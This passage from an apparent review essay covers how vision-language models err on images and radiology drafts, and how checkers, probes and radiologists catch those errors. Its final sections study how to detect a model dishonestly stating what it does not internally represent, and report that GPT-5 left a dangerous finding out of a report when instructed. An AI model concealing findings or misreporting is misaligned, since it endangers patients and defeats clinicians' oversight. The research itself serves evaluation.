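Such a map looks like an eye tracker's heat map, but a model receives all the patches at once, while a radiologist sees fine detail only near each fixation. A nodule far from every fixation therefore probably went unseen. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, note this difference in their comparison of four small captioning models with 49 people looking at the same 200 photographs. People explored each scene to find what was worth describing, while the models read all 196 patches together. A low weight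 on a patch is therefore weak evidence that the model missed what was there. An attention map also has no viewing time, which Kundel and colleagues needed to separate recognition errors from decision errors.

A model also has more than one map, because each layer can contain several "heads" with their own weights. Two of the four captioning models had 32 heads each, and Christian and colleagues reported the one that best matched human gaze. The other two models matched gaze even better, with 81% to 89% of the agreement between one person and another. Yet their maps were almost uniform, with some weight on about 195 patches, whereas people concentrated on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The measure of agreement compared only how the areas ranked, so tiny differences in weight were enough for a high score.

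Asking a model where it would look gives a closer match to human gaze than its attention weights do. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked two VLMs to list the points they would examine in everyday scenes, either to find an object or to memorize the scene. The correlation between Qwen3-VL's points and people's fixations was 0.73 when both searched for an object that was present, but 0.15 when the people were memorizing the scene instead. In the search task, the order of the points hardly matched the order of people's fixations. A model could list plausible points because it has learned where objects usually are, so the list does not show which areas its answer depended on.

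Developers can also train attention maps to resemble human gaze. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) did this with first-person video. With this training, 68% of the model's ten most heavily weighted patches fell within the area of human gaze, up from 42%. The model also performed its tasks better, but a map that more closely resembles gaze does not necessarily show what the model recognized.

Some researchers claim, based on attention maps, that models often "see" the evidence and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used photographs and documents in which people had marked the area containing the answer. In several families of VLMs, the deeper layers gave this area more weight than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes the same pattern in Qwen2.5-VL-7B with altered pictures, such as a three-legged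 animal. The model attended to the altered detail but answered from what it had memorized about normal animals.

These could be recognition errors or decision errors. A large attention weight on the right area is comparable at most to a radiologist's gaze landing on a nodule, which doesn't show whether the radiologist recognized it. Liu and colleagues also had to filter out stray bright patches in the attention maps, in areas unrelated to the question. Their stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which they used the model's own attention to highlight part of the image and then asked the question again. Accuracy improved, so the maps did contain useful information. But highlighting could help a model recognize a detail or use one it had already recognized.

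### Where an agent zooms in

Some newer models work as agents that crop and enlarge parts of an image before they answer. These crops are the closest thing to a record of a radiologist's gaze, because the model chooses them in turn and each can show detail that is hard to see in the full image.

In *PixelEyes*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) used agents' crops of an image to separate failures to find a target from failures to use it once found. Their test, Pinpoint-Bench, has 433 very large photographs in which the target fills 0.07% of the image on average. One agent, Mini-o3, made a crop that touched the target in 78.5% of trials but answered correctly in only 44.3%. So in at least 34% of trials, it made a crop that touched the target and still answered wrongly. These trials account for at least 61% of its wrong answers. That is close to the result of the 1978 experiment, in which clinicians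 had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed.

The similarity is suggestive, but the two measures are not equivalent. A crop counts as finding the target if it overlaps it by a single pixel, so a crop of half the image can count without making the target much clearer. Crops also don't show everything an agent relies on. Another agent, DeepEyes, made crops that overlapped the target in only 20.8% of trials but answered 39.7% correctly, so in many trials it must have used the full image or guessed.

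### Probes

Researchers can also read a model's activations with a probe, as Liang and colleagues did to find abnormalities that a model had left out of its reports. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of how VLMs judge hazards on construction sites, gives the usual form:

p = σ(w · h + c).

Here h is a list of numbers that summarizes the activations in one layer, w is a list of weights, and c is a constant. σ converts the result into the probability p that, for example, an excavator is present. Researchers choose w and c using images for which they know the answer, then test the probe on other images.

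Probes at different points in a model can suggest where it loses information. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses them to study how models read charts. If a probe cannot recover a data point's position from the image encoder, the failure is "perceptual". If the encoder contains the position but the language model does not use it, the failure is in "extraction". In the running example, if a probe could not recover any sign of the nodule from the encoder, that would suggest the model never detected it.

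However, a probe may respond to something other than the finding. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports probes for pneumothorax, which doctors often treat by inserting a drain into the chest. For the model Lingshu, the probe's area under the ROC curve was 0.786 on one collection of X-rays, but 0.598 when patients with both pneumothorax and a drain were left out. The probe had partly learned to recognize the drain. This check used only 92 images, and the researchers relied more on a second collection with cleaner labels. In that collection, even models that kept answering "no" carried some information about pneumothorax, but less than models that answered well.

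Those wrong answers are hard to classify as either recognition or decision errors, because the evidence inside the model was weak and the model then failed to use it. Recognition and decision errors may lie on a similar continuum in people.

A probe that responds only to the finding shows that the information is available to the model, but it doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to intervene, for example by hiding the finding or rewording the question.

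### Four tests in sequence

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, arranged several such interventions into a decision tree. They asked four VLMs (Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B) factual questions about photographs of celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They dropped any question that one of the models could answer from a blank white image. That left 6,979 questions, and the tree has a yes-or-no test at each of four points:

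1. Does the model recognize what the photograph shows? It must say yes to the correct name and no to three wrong names of the same type.
2. If it does not, did it recognize the same photograph before the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded it?
3. If it does recognize the subject, does it answer the original question correctly?
4. If its answer is wrong, does it answer correctly once the question names the subject?

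In one example, a model placed Mukden Palace, which is in Shenyang, in Beijing. When asked whether the photograph showed Mukden Palace, it said no and named the Forbidden City, so the error arose in identifying the building, before the model had to recall its location. In another, a model recognised a pale tussock moth but gave its native region as the east coast of North America instead of Europe and Asia, so the error arose after recognition.

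The tests lead to five outcomes. For each outcome, the table gives the remedy and the range of shares across the four models. It has no shares for visual-evidence failures because the researchers created these by degrading photographs that the models had recognized.

| Outcome | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-evidence failure | – | – | GPT-5 repairs the image |
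| Unknown entity | 9–23% | 6–26% | GPT-5 identifies and describes the subject |
| Unrecallable fact | 14–21% | 13–21% | The model names the subject, and GPT-5 puts the name in the question |
| Unknown fact | 37–38% | 51–64% | GPT-5 supplies relevant facts |
| Success | up to 35% | up to 21% | None |

An "unrecallable fact" is one the model can give when the question names the subject, but not when it has to get the name from the photograph. None of Kim and Mansfield's twelve types describes this error. An "unknown fact" resembles their "lack of knowledge", which made up only 3% of the radiologists' errors. Unknown facts are much more common here because Vo and colleagues chose questions that require factual knowledge.

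The recognition test is strict. A model that guesses yes or no at random passes 1 time in 16. But a model that always accepts the right name and accepts each wrong name 10% of the time would fail on 27% of the photographs, even though it might know the subject of every one.

Vo and colleagues then trained probes on the model's activations to predict the result of each test before the model answered. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best type of probe averaged 97.0 for separating degraded photographs from unknown subjects, where random guessing scored 31.4. A probe could have succeeded just by detecting blur, though, because only one group's photographs were degraded. For separating unknown facts, which the model lacked, from unrecallable ones, which it failed to retrieve, the best probe scored 53.5, barely above the 49.8 for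 random guessing.

When the researchers applied the remedy for each question's predicted outcome, the four models' accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, went from 6.3% to 45.6% on plants and animals. This shows that the whole procedure is better than no help at all. It is weaker evidence for the tree itself, because most of the gain usually came from cases where GPT-5 supplied facts, and a stronger model's facts might have helped whichever questions received them. Better evidence for the tree is that four separate probes predicted the outcomes more accurately than one probe choosing among all five (49.2 compared with 41.2).

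Vo and colleagues describe the outcomes as the results of particular tests on a particular model, not as the true causes of errors, and accept that an error may have more than one source. The tree also concerns clear photographs of things with names, and has no test for search. To adapt it to the missing nodule, a researcher could ask the model whether there is a nodule in the right upper lung, and also ask about three findings that are absent. The researcher would need to run a further test with the nodule erased, because Gurram and colleagues found that models often report lesions that are no longer in the image.

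### Which stage fails most often in medicine?

In *Beyond Classification Accuracy*, Jing, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested models on Neural-MedBench, a set of 200 tasks based on 120 neurology cases, with brain scans, patient histories and clinical notes. Two neurologists independently classified 100 randomly chosen wrong answers by the stage at which the error occurred, then resolved their disagreements. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82.

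- Reasoning failures, in which the model described the features correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, made up 51%.
- Perceptual failures, such as missing a lesion, made up 27%.
- Visual hallucinations, or invented findings, made up 13%.
- Gaps in medical knowledge made up 9%.

This is almost the reverse of the pattern in radiologists, for whom Brady puts perceptual errors at 60–80%. It also differs from RadLE, which emphasized perceptual failures. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because RadLE classifies invented findings as perceptual. Applying that definition to Neural-MedBench would raise its perceptual share to 40%, with reasoning and knowledge still accounting for 60%.

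The choice of cases probably explains more. A reader could solve each RadLE case from one image, but Jing and colleagues chose cases that required doctors to combine scans with other information, and used baseline models to remove the easy ones. A test built to make reasoning difficult will produce many reasoning failures. Neither benchmark can establish which stage fails most often in ordinary radiology.

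The neurologists also had to infer the stage of each error from the model's answer. If the clinical notes mention weakness on one side, a model can correctly guess that there is a lesion on the opposite side of the brain without detecting it in the scan. An error elsewhere in its answer would then look like a failure of reasoning about a lesion it had seen. High agreement between the neurologists shows that they applied the definitions consistently, but they could have made the same wrong inference.

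### Models in visual-search experiments

Another way to compare models with people is to have both look for a target among distractors, a simple search task that psychologists have long used. A red square among blue ones "pops out", and people find it equally fast however many blue squares there are. A target defined by a combination of features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, takes longer to find as distractors are added.

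*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) compared three models with 90 people. The models had to identify which quarter of an image contained the target. When one circle was much larger than the rest, GPT-4o chose the right quarter 83% of the time, regardless of how many other circles there were. When the target was slightly larger, accuracy was 43% and fell as circles were added. GPT-4o also easily found a 2 among 5s when the 2 was a different color, but when all the digits were the same color, it did worse as more were added. People showed similar patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results were less similar to people's, and Llama 3.2 90B did poorly on most of the tasks.

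In images of shaded spheres, GPT-4o found a sphere lit from below more often than one lit from above (73% compared with 55%). People are also better at spotting objects lit from below, perhaps because light usually comes from above and an object lit differently stands out.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, ran a larger comparison with 1,250 people and three small Google models. Both groups looked for a solid yellow square, or a yellow cube in three-dimensional scenes, among up to 256 objects. Conditions that were hard for people were usually hard for the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their error rates across 18 conditions.

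People and the models nevertheless made different kinds of errors. People took longer when there was no target and were more accurate on those images. The models often favoured one answer. They made mostly omissions when the distractors differed from the target only in surface texture, missing about half of the targets in the largest displays but almost never reporting one that was absent. They made mostly commissions when the distractors were yellow circles and blue squares, missing at most 9% of targets but reporting an absent one in more than half of the largest displays.

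Adding blue circles to the yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people, probably because they could ignore everything blue and check only the yellow shapes. It made the search harder for the models, which answered in a single pass and apparently did not narrow the choice first.

Zhang and colleagues think the models' one-sided answers arise when the models decide, because the errors depended little on where the target was. But a model that perceives equally poorly at every location would produce the same pattern. The correlation of 0.82 does not establish a shared mechanism, since crowded displays of similar objects would be difficult for almost any system. The three models were also small and answered without step-by-step reasoning, although Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wick that found a similar reversal in reasoning models. Neither search experiment included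 a second target, so neither can show whether models are prone to satisfaction of search.

### Anchoring, availability and premature closure

Researchers also use the names of human biases to explain model errors. For example, the RadLE team read GPT-5's reasoning traces for signs of anchoring on a first idea, premature closure and availability bias (a preference for common diagnoses).

These names are useful because physicians already know them and they describe patterns that "wrong diagnosis" does not. They also help in choosing what to test next. Reasoning traces are not arbitrary, either. In Zhang's study of gaze, Qwen3-VL's traces were closer in meaning to the target when it searched for an object, and closer to words such as "striking" and "noticeable" when it viewed a scene to memorise it.

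However, a trace can be relevant to the task without showing what caused the answer. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models wrote plausible explanations that had little to do with their internal computations. Suppose a model writes that a rare blood-vessel disorder is possible but pneumonia is more likely. It may have favored pneumonia because the word is common in radiology reports. It may also have failed to detect the abnormal vessel, or settled on pneumonia before it wrote the explanation. The trace could be the same in each case, but each cause would need a different remedy.

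The same objection applies in part to people. *CheXthought* contains more than 100,000 spoken explanations from 501 radiologists and trainees, who traced the relevant parts of each X-ray with a cursor as they talked. The researchers caution that the cursor shows what participants deliberately pointed to, not where they looked. A radiologist's explanation can also leave out what led to the diagnosis. But psychologists who study human biases do not have to rely on explanations, because they can change what people see first, or how common a target is, and measure the effect.

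Researchers sometimes apply the names to models without such a test. Jing and colleagues attribute "significant anchoring bias" to VLMs, which they say often keep their first hypothesis when new evidence contradicts it. They describe medical students as better at correcting themselves over several rounds of dialogue. Yet the students answered 6.0% of the dialogue tasks correctly, and ten of the 16 models scored higher, including GPT-5 at 19.5%. The students did better on these tasks than on complex single-round cases, where they scored 3.3%, while GPT-5 did worse than its 28.3% on those cases. But the tasks were different, so the scores cannot show that a failure to revise hypotheses caused GPT-5's drop.

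Gong and colleagues call the gap between finding a target and answering correctly "inattentional blindness". But the radiologists who missed the gorilla weren't looking for one, whereas Mini-o3 was looking for the object it failed to use, so its errors are closer to recognition or decision errors.

Researchers can use a controlled experiment to justify naming a bias without relying on the trace. To test for anchoring, they could give a model the same X-ray with the same facts in a different order, or put a wrong diagnosis first, and see whether the answer moves toward whatever came first. Nguyen and colleagues came close when they misled models with false explanations of PET/CT scans. To test for availability, researchers could change how often a diagnosis appears in the training data. Kobayashi and colleagues did something similar when they made models report a finding less often by deleting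 mentions of it from training reports. "Anchoring" and "availability" would then name measured effects, even if their mechanisms differ from those in people.

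## Which errors can be caught, and what does reducing one kind do to the others?

A radiologist who checks an AI draft needs to notice an error, but doesn't need to know whether it arose in seeing, recognizing or deciding. In the running example, a radiologist who reads "enlarged heart" knows to check the heart. "Right pleural effusion" also gives them a place to look, although it is the wrong one. The draft doesn't mention the nodule at all, so to find it the radiologist has to search the whole X-ray again and compare the result with the draft.

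Errors of omission should therefore be harder to catch than errors of commission, but the evidence is mixed. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of programs that check AI-written clinical notes, cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed texts with planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and about the same share of the factual errors. A false statement may be easier to check, but that helps only if the reader tries to check it, and these physicians probably took most statements on trust.

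The share of omissions a reader catches also depends on what they can compare the text with. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reviews other research in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions. Twelve radiologists found an average of 61.8% of omissions detectable from a report's wording alone, but individual results ranged from 42% to 92%.

### Checkers that read only the report

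Many automatic checkers never receive the image. In an early test, Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in half of a set of 200 radiology reports, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. GPT-4 and six radiologists then proofread all 200. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024). The two senior radiologists averaged 89.3% and the other four 80.0%.

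GPT-4 matched the senior radiologists at detecting omissions and beat the others, but Diagnostic Imaging's *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?* reports that it caught only 78% of confusions between left and right, compared with 91% for senior radiologists and 89% for residents. We would expect the opposite from the argument about omissions. However, a proofreader can catch an omission only if it leaves a trace in the text, such as a missing word or a conclusion that lacks a finding described earlier, and a nodule that is never mentioned in the report leaves no such trace.

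Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, trained Llama-3-70B on reports in which GPT-4 had inserted errors. The model's F1 scores were 0.83 for transcription errors, 0.77 each for left-right and negation errors, and 0.75 for errors about change over time. In the paper's examples, all but the transcription errors are contradictions between a report's description of the image and its conclusion.

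Sun and colleagues then ran this model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 of them (about 1.1%). Two radiologists reviewed 200 of these flagged reports. Both confirmed the error in 99 (about 50%), and at least one did in 163 (about 82%). They reviewed only flagged reports, so this test does not measure how many errors the models missed.

A stricter review of everyday reports found many more errors. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes 117 true errors in 800 consecutive reports (14.6%), most often omissions. The model's flags were correct 56.5% of the time.

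These checkers probably wouldn't help with the running example, because the draft is wrong about the heart, the effusion and the nodule but contains no internal contradictions.

### Checkers that also use the image

A checker can catch an omission that leaves no trace in the text only if it has its own list of what the image shows. RAD-LINTER, the program described in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, gets this list from an image classifier that scores nine findings from 0 to 1. A small language model then compares the scores with the report. A high-scoring finding that the report denies or leaves out counts as an omission, and a low-scoring one that it affirms counts as a commission.

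The researchers designed their test so that a checker would need both the report and the scores. For example, if one report denied a partial lung collapse and another affirmed it, they paired each report once with a high score for this finding and once with a low one, which produced two matching pairs and two mismatched ones. A checker that ignored the scores would give the same answer twice for each report and be right half the time.

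RAD-LINTER was correct on 98.5% of 524 such pairs, versus 80.5% for a program using keywords and simple rules for negation. The two were almost equal on omissions (97.4% and 98.2%). The keyword program did worse on commissions, at 77.1%, because it had to determine whether the report really affirmed the finding. So omissions can be the easiest errors to catch once a list of findings exists.

This experiment did not test the difficult part, which is making the list. The classifier's scores counted as correct by definition and came from other patients' X-rays. About three-quarters of the test concerned just two findings, an enlarged heart and partial lung collapse.

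*RADAR* (Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder version of the task, in which models had to judge the scan themselves. It collected 255 edits from cases in which senior radiologists had revised trainees' reports on emergency abdominal CT scans. Of these, 171 (67%) were additions, 55 were corrections and 29 were clarifications. Expert readers who look at the scan again can therefore catch many omissions, although these data do not show how many they overlook. Some of the additions were not errors by the trainees, who at night often look only for urgent findings. A radiologist rated the discrepancy as negligible in 184 of the 255 edits.

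The researchers then mixed in false edits and asked models whether the scan supported each one. A model that always answered yes would have been right about 48% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the three models, was right up to 69% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 46% and 53%. All three were much better at telling additions from corrections (78% to 84%), which requires little more than reading the text.

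Scoring methods can use an independent list too. RadRef, the method by Schwartz and colleagues, estimates the probability I that each of up to 69 findings is present in an X-ray. Before weighting for relevance and certainty, a report gets I − 0.75 points for stating a finding, 0.25 − I for denying it and 0 for not mentioning it. A report therefore misses out on 0.25 points if it omits a finding that is certainly present, and loses 0.75 if it states one that is certainly absent. Although RadRef is designed to detect omissions, its scoring penalizes false findings more heavily.

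Schwartz and colleagues compared pairs of reports on the same X-ray and checked how often each method agreed with radiologists about which report had fewer errors.

| Method | What it compares the report with | Agreement on false findings | Agreement on omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RadFact | Reference report | 76.9% | 55.8% |
| CRIMSON | Reference report | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| RadRef | Findings estimated from the X-ray | 69.8% | 70.2% |

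RadFact and CRIMSON, which both rely on a reference report, agreed with radiologists better on false findings than on omissions, as the argument about omissions predicts. RadRef did not show this gap, partly because it did worse than they did on false findings. On omissions, RadRef was clearly better than RadFact but not clearly better than CRIMSON. However, CRIMSON needs a radiologist's report, which does not exist yet when a hospital asks a model for a draft.

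Neither RadRef nor RAD-LINTER would catch the effusion reported on the wrong side. RadRef does not score left and right, and RAD-LINTER receives a single score for effusion that does not specify the side.

### Radiologists who edit AI drafts

Most plans for using AI drafts rely on a radiologist to correct and sign them. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, simulated this with one radiologist and two trainees, who reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from a draft for half of the scans and from the usual template, which describes a normal patient, for the rest. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and add one to three errors, such as false findings or omissions, to half of them.

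The final reports contained an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors with drafts and 0.38 with the template, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with drafts. Acosta and colleagues did not divide the errors by type, and 59 reports would have been too few to compare the types anyway.

Two features of the experiment probably affected which errors the readers caught. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, true or false, which draws attention to errors of commission but can't mark a missing finding. The normal template was also a faulty draft for any patient with an abnormality, because it denied or left out the abnormality. The experiment therefore compared two imperfect starting points and doesn't show how readers would have done with a blank page.

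Studies of real drafts have also been encouraging. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists who edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports scored 4.27 on a scale of agreement with expert reviewers, compared with 4.09 for those who wrote their own reports. Morton's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes a Northwestern University study in which drafts made documentation 15.5% more efficient without reducing accuracy.

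The largest study comes from Aidoc, a company that develops AI for radiology. In November 2026, it released preliminary results for First Read, an investigational system that drafts reports. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), independent specialists rated reports on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which radiologists had used the system. They found clinically important discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

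The company produced this evidence about its own product. The blinded ratings make it stronger than a survey of users, but differences in cases or radiologists between the two groups could explain part of the result. The rates also combine all kinds of error, so radiologists may have missed less, raised fewer false alarms or both.

### Automation bias

Better average results do not show that radiologists catch the errors in an AI's draft. Their results may improve because the AI is usually right, even if they follow it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

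*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the clearest experiment. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than correct, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

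The effect may not be specific to AI. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made readers less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human.

An AI can mislead a reader by reporting something false or by omitting something real. Taib and colleagues tracked radiologists' eyes to compare the effects of these two errors. When the AI wrongly reported nothing, the radiologists searched the image less, which could lead them to miss cancers. When it wrongly flagged something, they also spent less time looking, but they usually rejected the false alarm, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). This supports the idea that omissions are the more dangerous errors in a draft, because a reader who trusts a clean result may never search for what it missed.

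Other experiments did not find this difference. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and in 76% of its false alarms, although another figure in the paper implies 70% for false alarms. Unlike a radiologist looking for an unexpected cancer, these readers had a list of specific heart and stomach findings to judge, so they may have checked each one whatever the AI reported.

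Radiologists sometimes overrule AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI in 86 instances. They were right in 76 of these, correcting 52 of the AI's misses and 24 of its false alarms. But a count of disagreements leaves out the cases where radiologists accepted a wrong answer, so it cannot measure how strong automation bias was.

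Second readers in breast screening may be more skeptical of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the odds that a wrong first opinion was corrected in the final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from AI as when it came from a person. Final accuracy was still lower when AI read first (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms.

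Training may help. *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites research by Bernstein and colleagues suggesting that wrong AI results influence radiologists less if they have learned to expect both misses and false alarms. It may also help to have radiologists read the image before they open the draft, so that they have an independent list of findings, but this would use up some of the time that drafts are supposed to save.

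### What fewer false alarms cost

Developers can make a model report less instead of relying on someone to catch its false findings. This raises the model's decision threshold. In the standard equal-variance model of signal detection, a higher threshold leads to more omissions unless the AI also gets better at telling real findings from false ones.

The model assumes that every case produces some amount of evidence for disease. The amount varies from case to case according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average is 0 for healthy patients and d for patients with the disease, so d measures how well the reader can tell them apart. A reader who reports disease whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold t has

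false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t) and sensitivity = Φ(d − t),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

If a reader has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate, the false-positive rate puts the threshold at 0.84, and the sensitivity then requires d to be 1.68. To reduce the false-positive rate to 5%, the reader has to raise the threshold to 1.64. Sensitivity then falls to Φ(0.04), or about 52%, so the reader misses about 48% of real abnormalities instead of 20%.

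Whether raising the threshold is worthwhile depends on how common the disease is. If 100 of 1,000 patients have it, the higher threshold prevents 135 false alarms and adds 28 misses. That is an improvement only if a miss is less than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. If 500 of the 1,000 have the disease, the same change prevents 75 false alarms and adds 142 misses.

In HalluCXR, Wang and Li had six models vote, and the results follow this pattern closely. The last column of the table shows how many findings a single reader would miss after raising the threshold to reach each false-positive rate, calculated using d from the first row (about 1.60).

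| Rule for accepting a finding | Absent findings reported | Real findings omitted | Omissions expected from the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one model reports it | 32.9% | 12.4% | – |
| At least two models | 14.9% | 30.0% | 29% |
| At least three models | 5.4% | 53.0% | 50% |
| At least four models | 0.8% | 72.7% | 79% |
| Votes weighted by each model's calibration | 9.9% | 35.8% | 38% |
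| Votes weighted by each model's record on that finding | 5.0% | 51.9% | 52% |

Requiring more votes therefore has almost the same effect as raising a threshold. The last rule omitted as many real findings as a higher threshold would. Weighting by calibration did slightly better than the formula predicts. These small differences could also arise because the equal-variance model is approximate.

Changing the threshold does not help with errors of localization. If the model in the running example required more evidence before mentioning an effusion, it might leave out the misplaced one, which would turn an error of localization into an omission. If it required more evidence only for the side, it could write "pleural effusion" without giving a side, which is correct but less informative.

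### Reducing both kinds of error

A reader can reduce misses without adding false alarms only by getting better at telling abnormal cases from normal ones, which means increasing d. To cut false positives to 5% while keeping 80% sensitivity, the reader in the example would need to increase d from 1.68 to 2.49, which would raise the area under the ROC curve from 0.88 to 0.96.

AI can improve radiologists' discrimination, at least in mammography. In January 2026, The Lancet published Gommers and colleagues' full results from a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and did not raise more false alarms. If the false-positive rate stayed the same, the higher detection rate corresponds to an increase in d of about 0.22. The same increase would reduce the example reader's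 misses from 20% to about 14% and leave false positives at 20%.

The benefit to patients is less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI support, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial also tested AI support on a narrow task, so it is not evidence that AI-written reports have the same effect.

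Readers can discriminate better with an AI's help and still show automation bias. In the fetal ultrasound study, readers followed most of the AI's errors, yet the area under their ROC curve rose from 0.69 to 0.90 when they used it. The AI was wrong in only 12% of cases, so following it usually improved their answers. Radiologists who use a good system may therefore make fewer errors overall, while a larger share of those errors comes from the system.

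The table below lists the best-supported detector and remedy for each kind of error. The evidence is weakest for localization errors, because most checkers either don't test location or test only for contradictions in the text.

| Error | Main causes in AI drafts | Best detector | Best remedy | Risk of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Phrases learned from reports, normal tissue mistaken for disease, a low decision threshold | A radiologist or program that checks each statement against the image | Better discrimination, and supplying missing information such as earlier scans | If developers raise the threshold instead, more omissions |
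| Omission | Small or rare findings the model does not detect, incomplete training reports, a narrow request | A list of findings that a radiologist or classifier makes from the image without relying on the draft | Better detection, followed by a second search with an open request | More false alarms, especially for rare findings |
| Localization | Left and right reversed, habits of phrasing, imprecise information about position | For contradictions, a program that reads the report; for a consistently wrong side, a radiologist who compares the text with a region marked on the image | Taking the side in the text directly from the marked region | A wrong region produces a wrong side that looks well supported |

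## When is a wrong report dishonest and not merely mistaken?

If an AI model drafts a report that says "right pleural effusion" when the fluid is on the left, a radiologist can correct the side without knowing where the model had located the fluid. The correction therefore doesn't show whether the draft was dishonest. It was dishonest if the model represented the fluid as left-sided and wrote "right" anyway. The radiologists' classifications have no name for this kind of error.

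### Good faith in the radiologists' schemes

None of Kim and Mansfield's twelve types of error covers a radiologist who writes something they do not believe. Brady explicitly presumes good faith when he describes radiologists who disagree as conscientious. This presumption is sensible for radiologists, who study errors to learn from them and seldom gain anything by inventing a finding, but presuming good faith in an AI system requires evidence.

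Research on accidents in other fields offers a broader scheme. *Human Error* (1990), by the psychologist James Reason, divides unsafe acts into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. A radiologist who sees fluid on the left but dictates "right" makes a slip, because the intention was correct but the action was not. A radiologist who means to mention a nodule but forgets after a phone call has a lapse. Taking the nodule for a blood vessel is a mistake, because the radiologist acts as intended but on a wrong judgment. Signing an AI's draft without opening the X-ray, against the hospital's rules, is a violation.

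Dishonesty is closest to violation, since both are deliberate, but either can occur without the other. People often break rules to save time, not to deceive, and the radiologist who signs without looking may believe every word of the draft. Shin's experiment with narrow requests separates the two in models. Claude Opus 4.8 usually broke a rule by being open, mentioning a dangerous finding even when the instructions forbade it, while GPT-5 obeyed and left the finding out. Dishonesty therefore works better as an extra question about any false statement than as a subtype of violation. The question is whether the person or model making the statement believed it.

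### Evidence that a model states what it does not represent

To show that a model's wrong report is dishonest, researchers need evidence that the model represents something different from what the report states. They can ask the model directly when the answer has no consequences, or train a probe on its activations. Neither method is conclusive, because a direct answer is only another statement, and a probe may respond to something that accompanies the finding, such as a chest drain, instead of the finding itself.

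A single mismatch between what a report says and what its author believes isn't enough to show dishonesty. A radiologist who means "left" but accidentally dictates "right" states something they don't believe, but nobody would call that a lie. Such a slip would probably be rare and usually disappear if the radiologist reread the report. A dishonest statement would probably recur in the same circumstances and depend on something other than the image, such as the answer a user hopes for.

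Researchers could test for dishonesty by keeping the X-ray the same and changing what the user says. Suppose a model answers "left" when asked neutrally which side an effusion is on, but "right" when the user expects it on the right. The user's expectation changed the answer, but it may also have changed the model's internal representation of the X-ray, since Nguyen and colleagues found that false explanations made models hallucinate more about scans. There would be good evidence of dishonesty only if a probe of that representation still indicated "left".

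### Findings left out and findings contradicted

An omission cannot be dishonest by the definition in *Truthful AI*. This applies even when a model encodes a finding but leaves it out of its report, which can look like concealment. Liang and colleagues used a probe to detect such findings.

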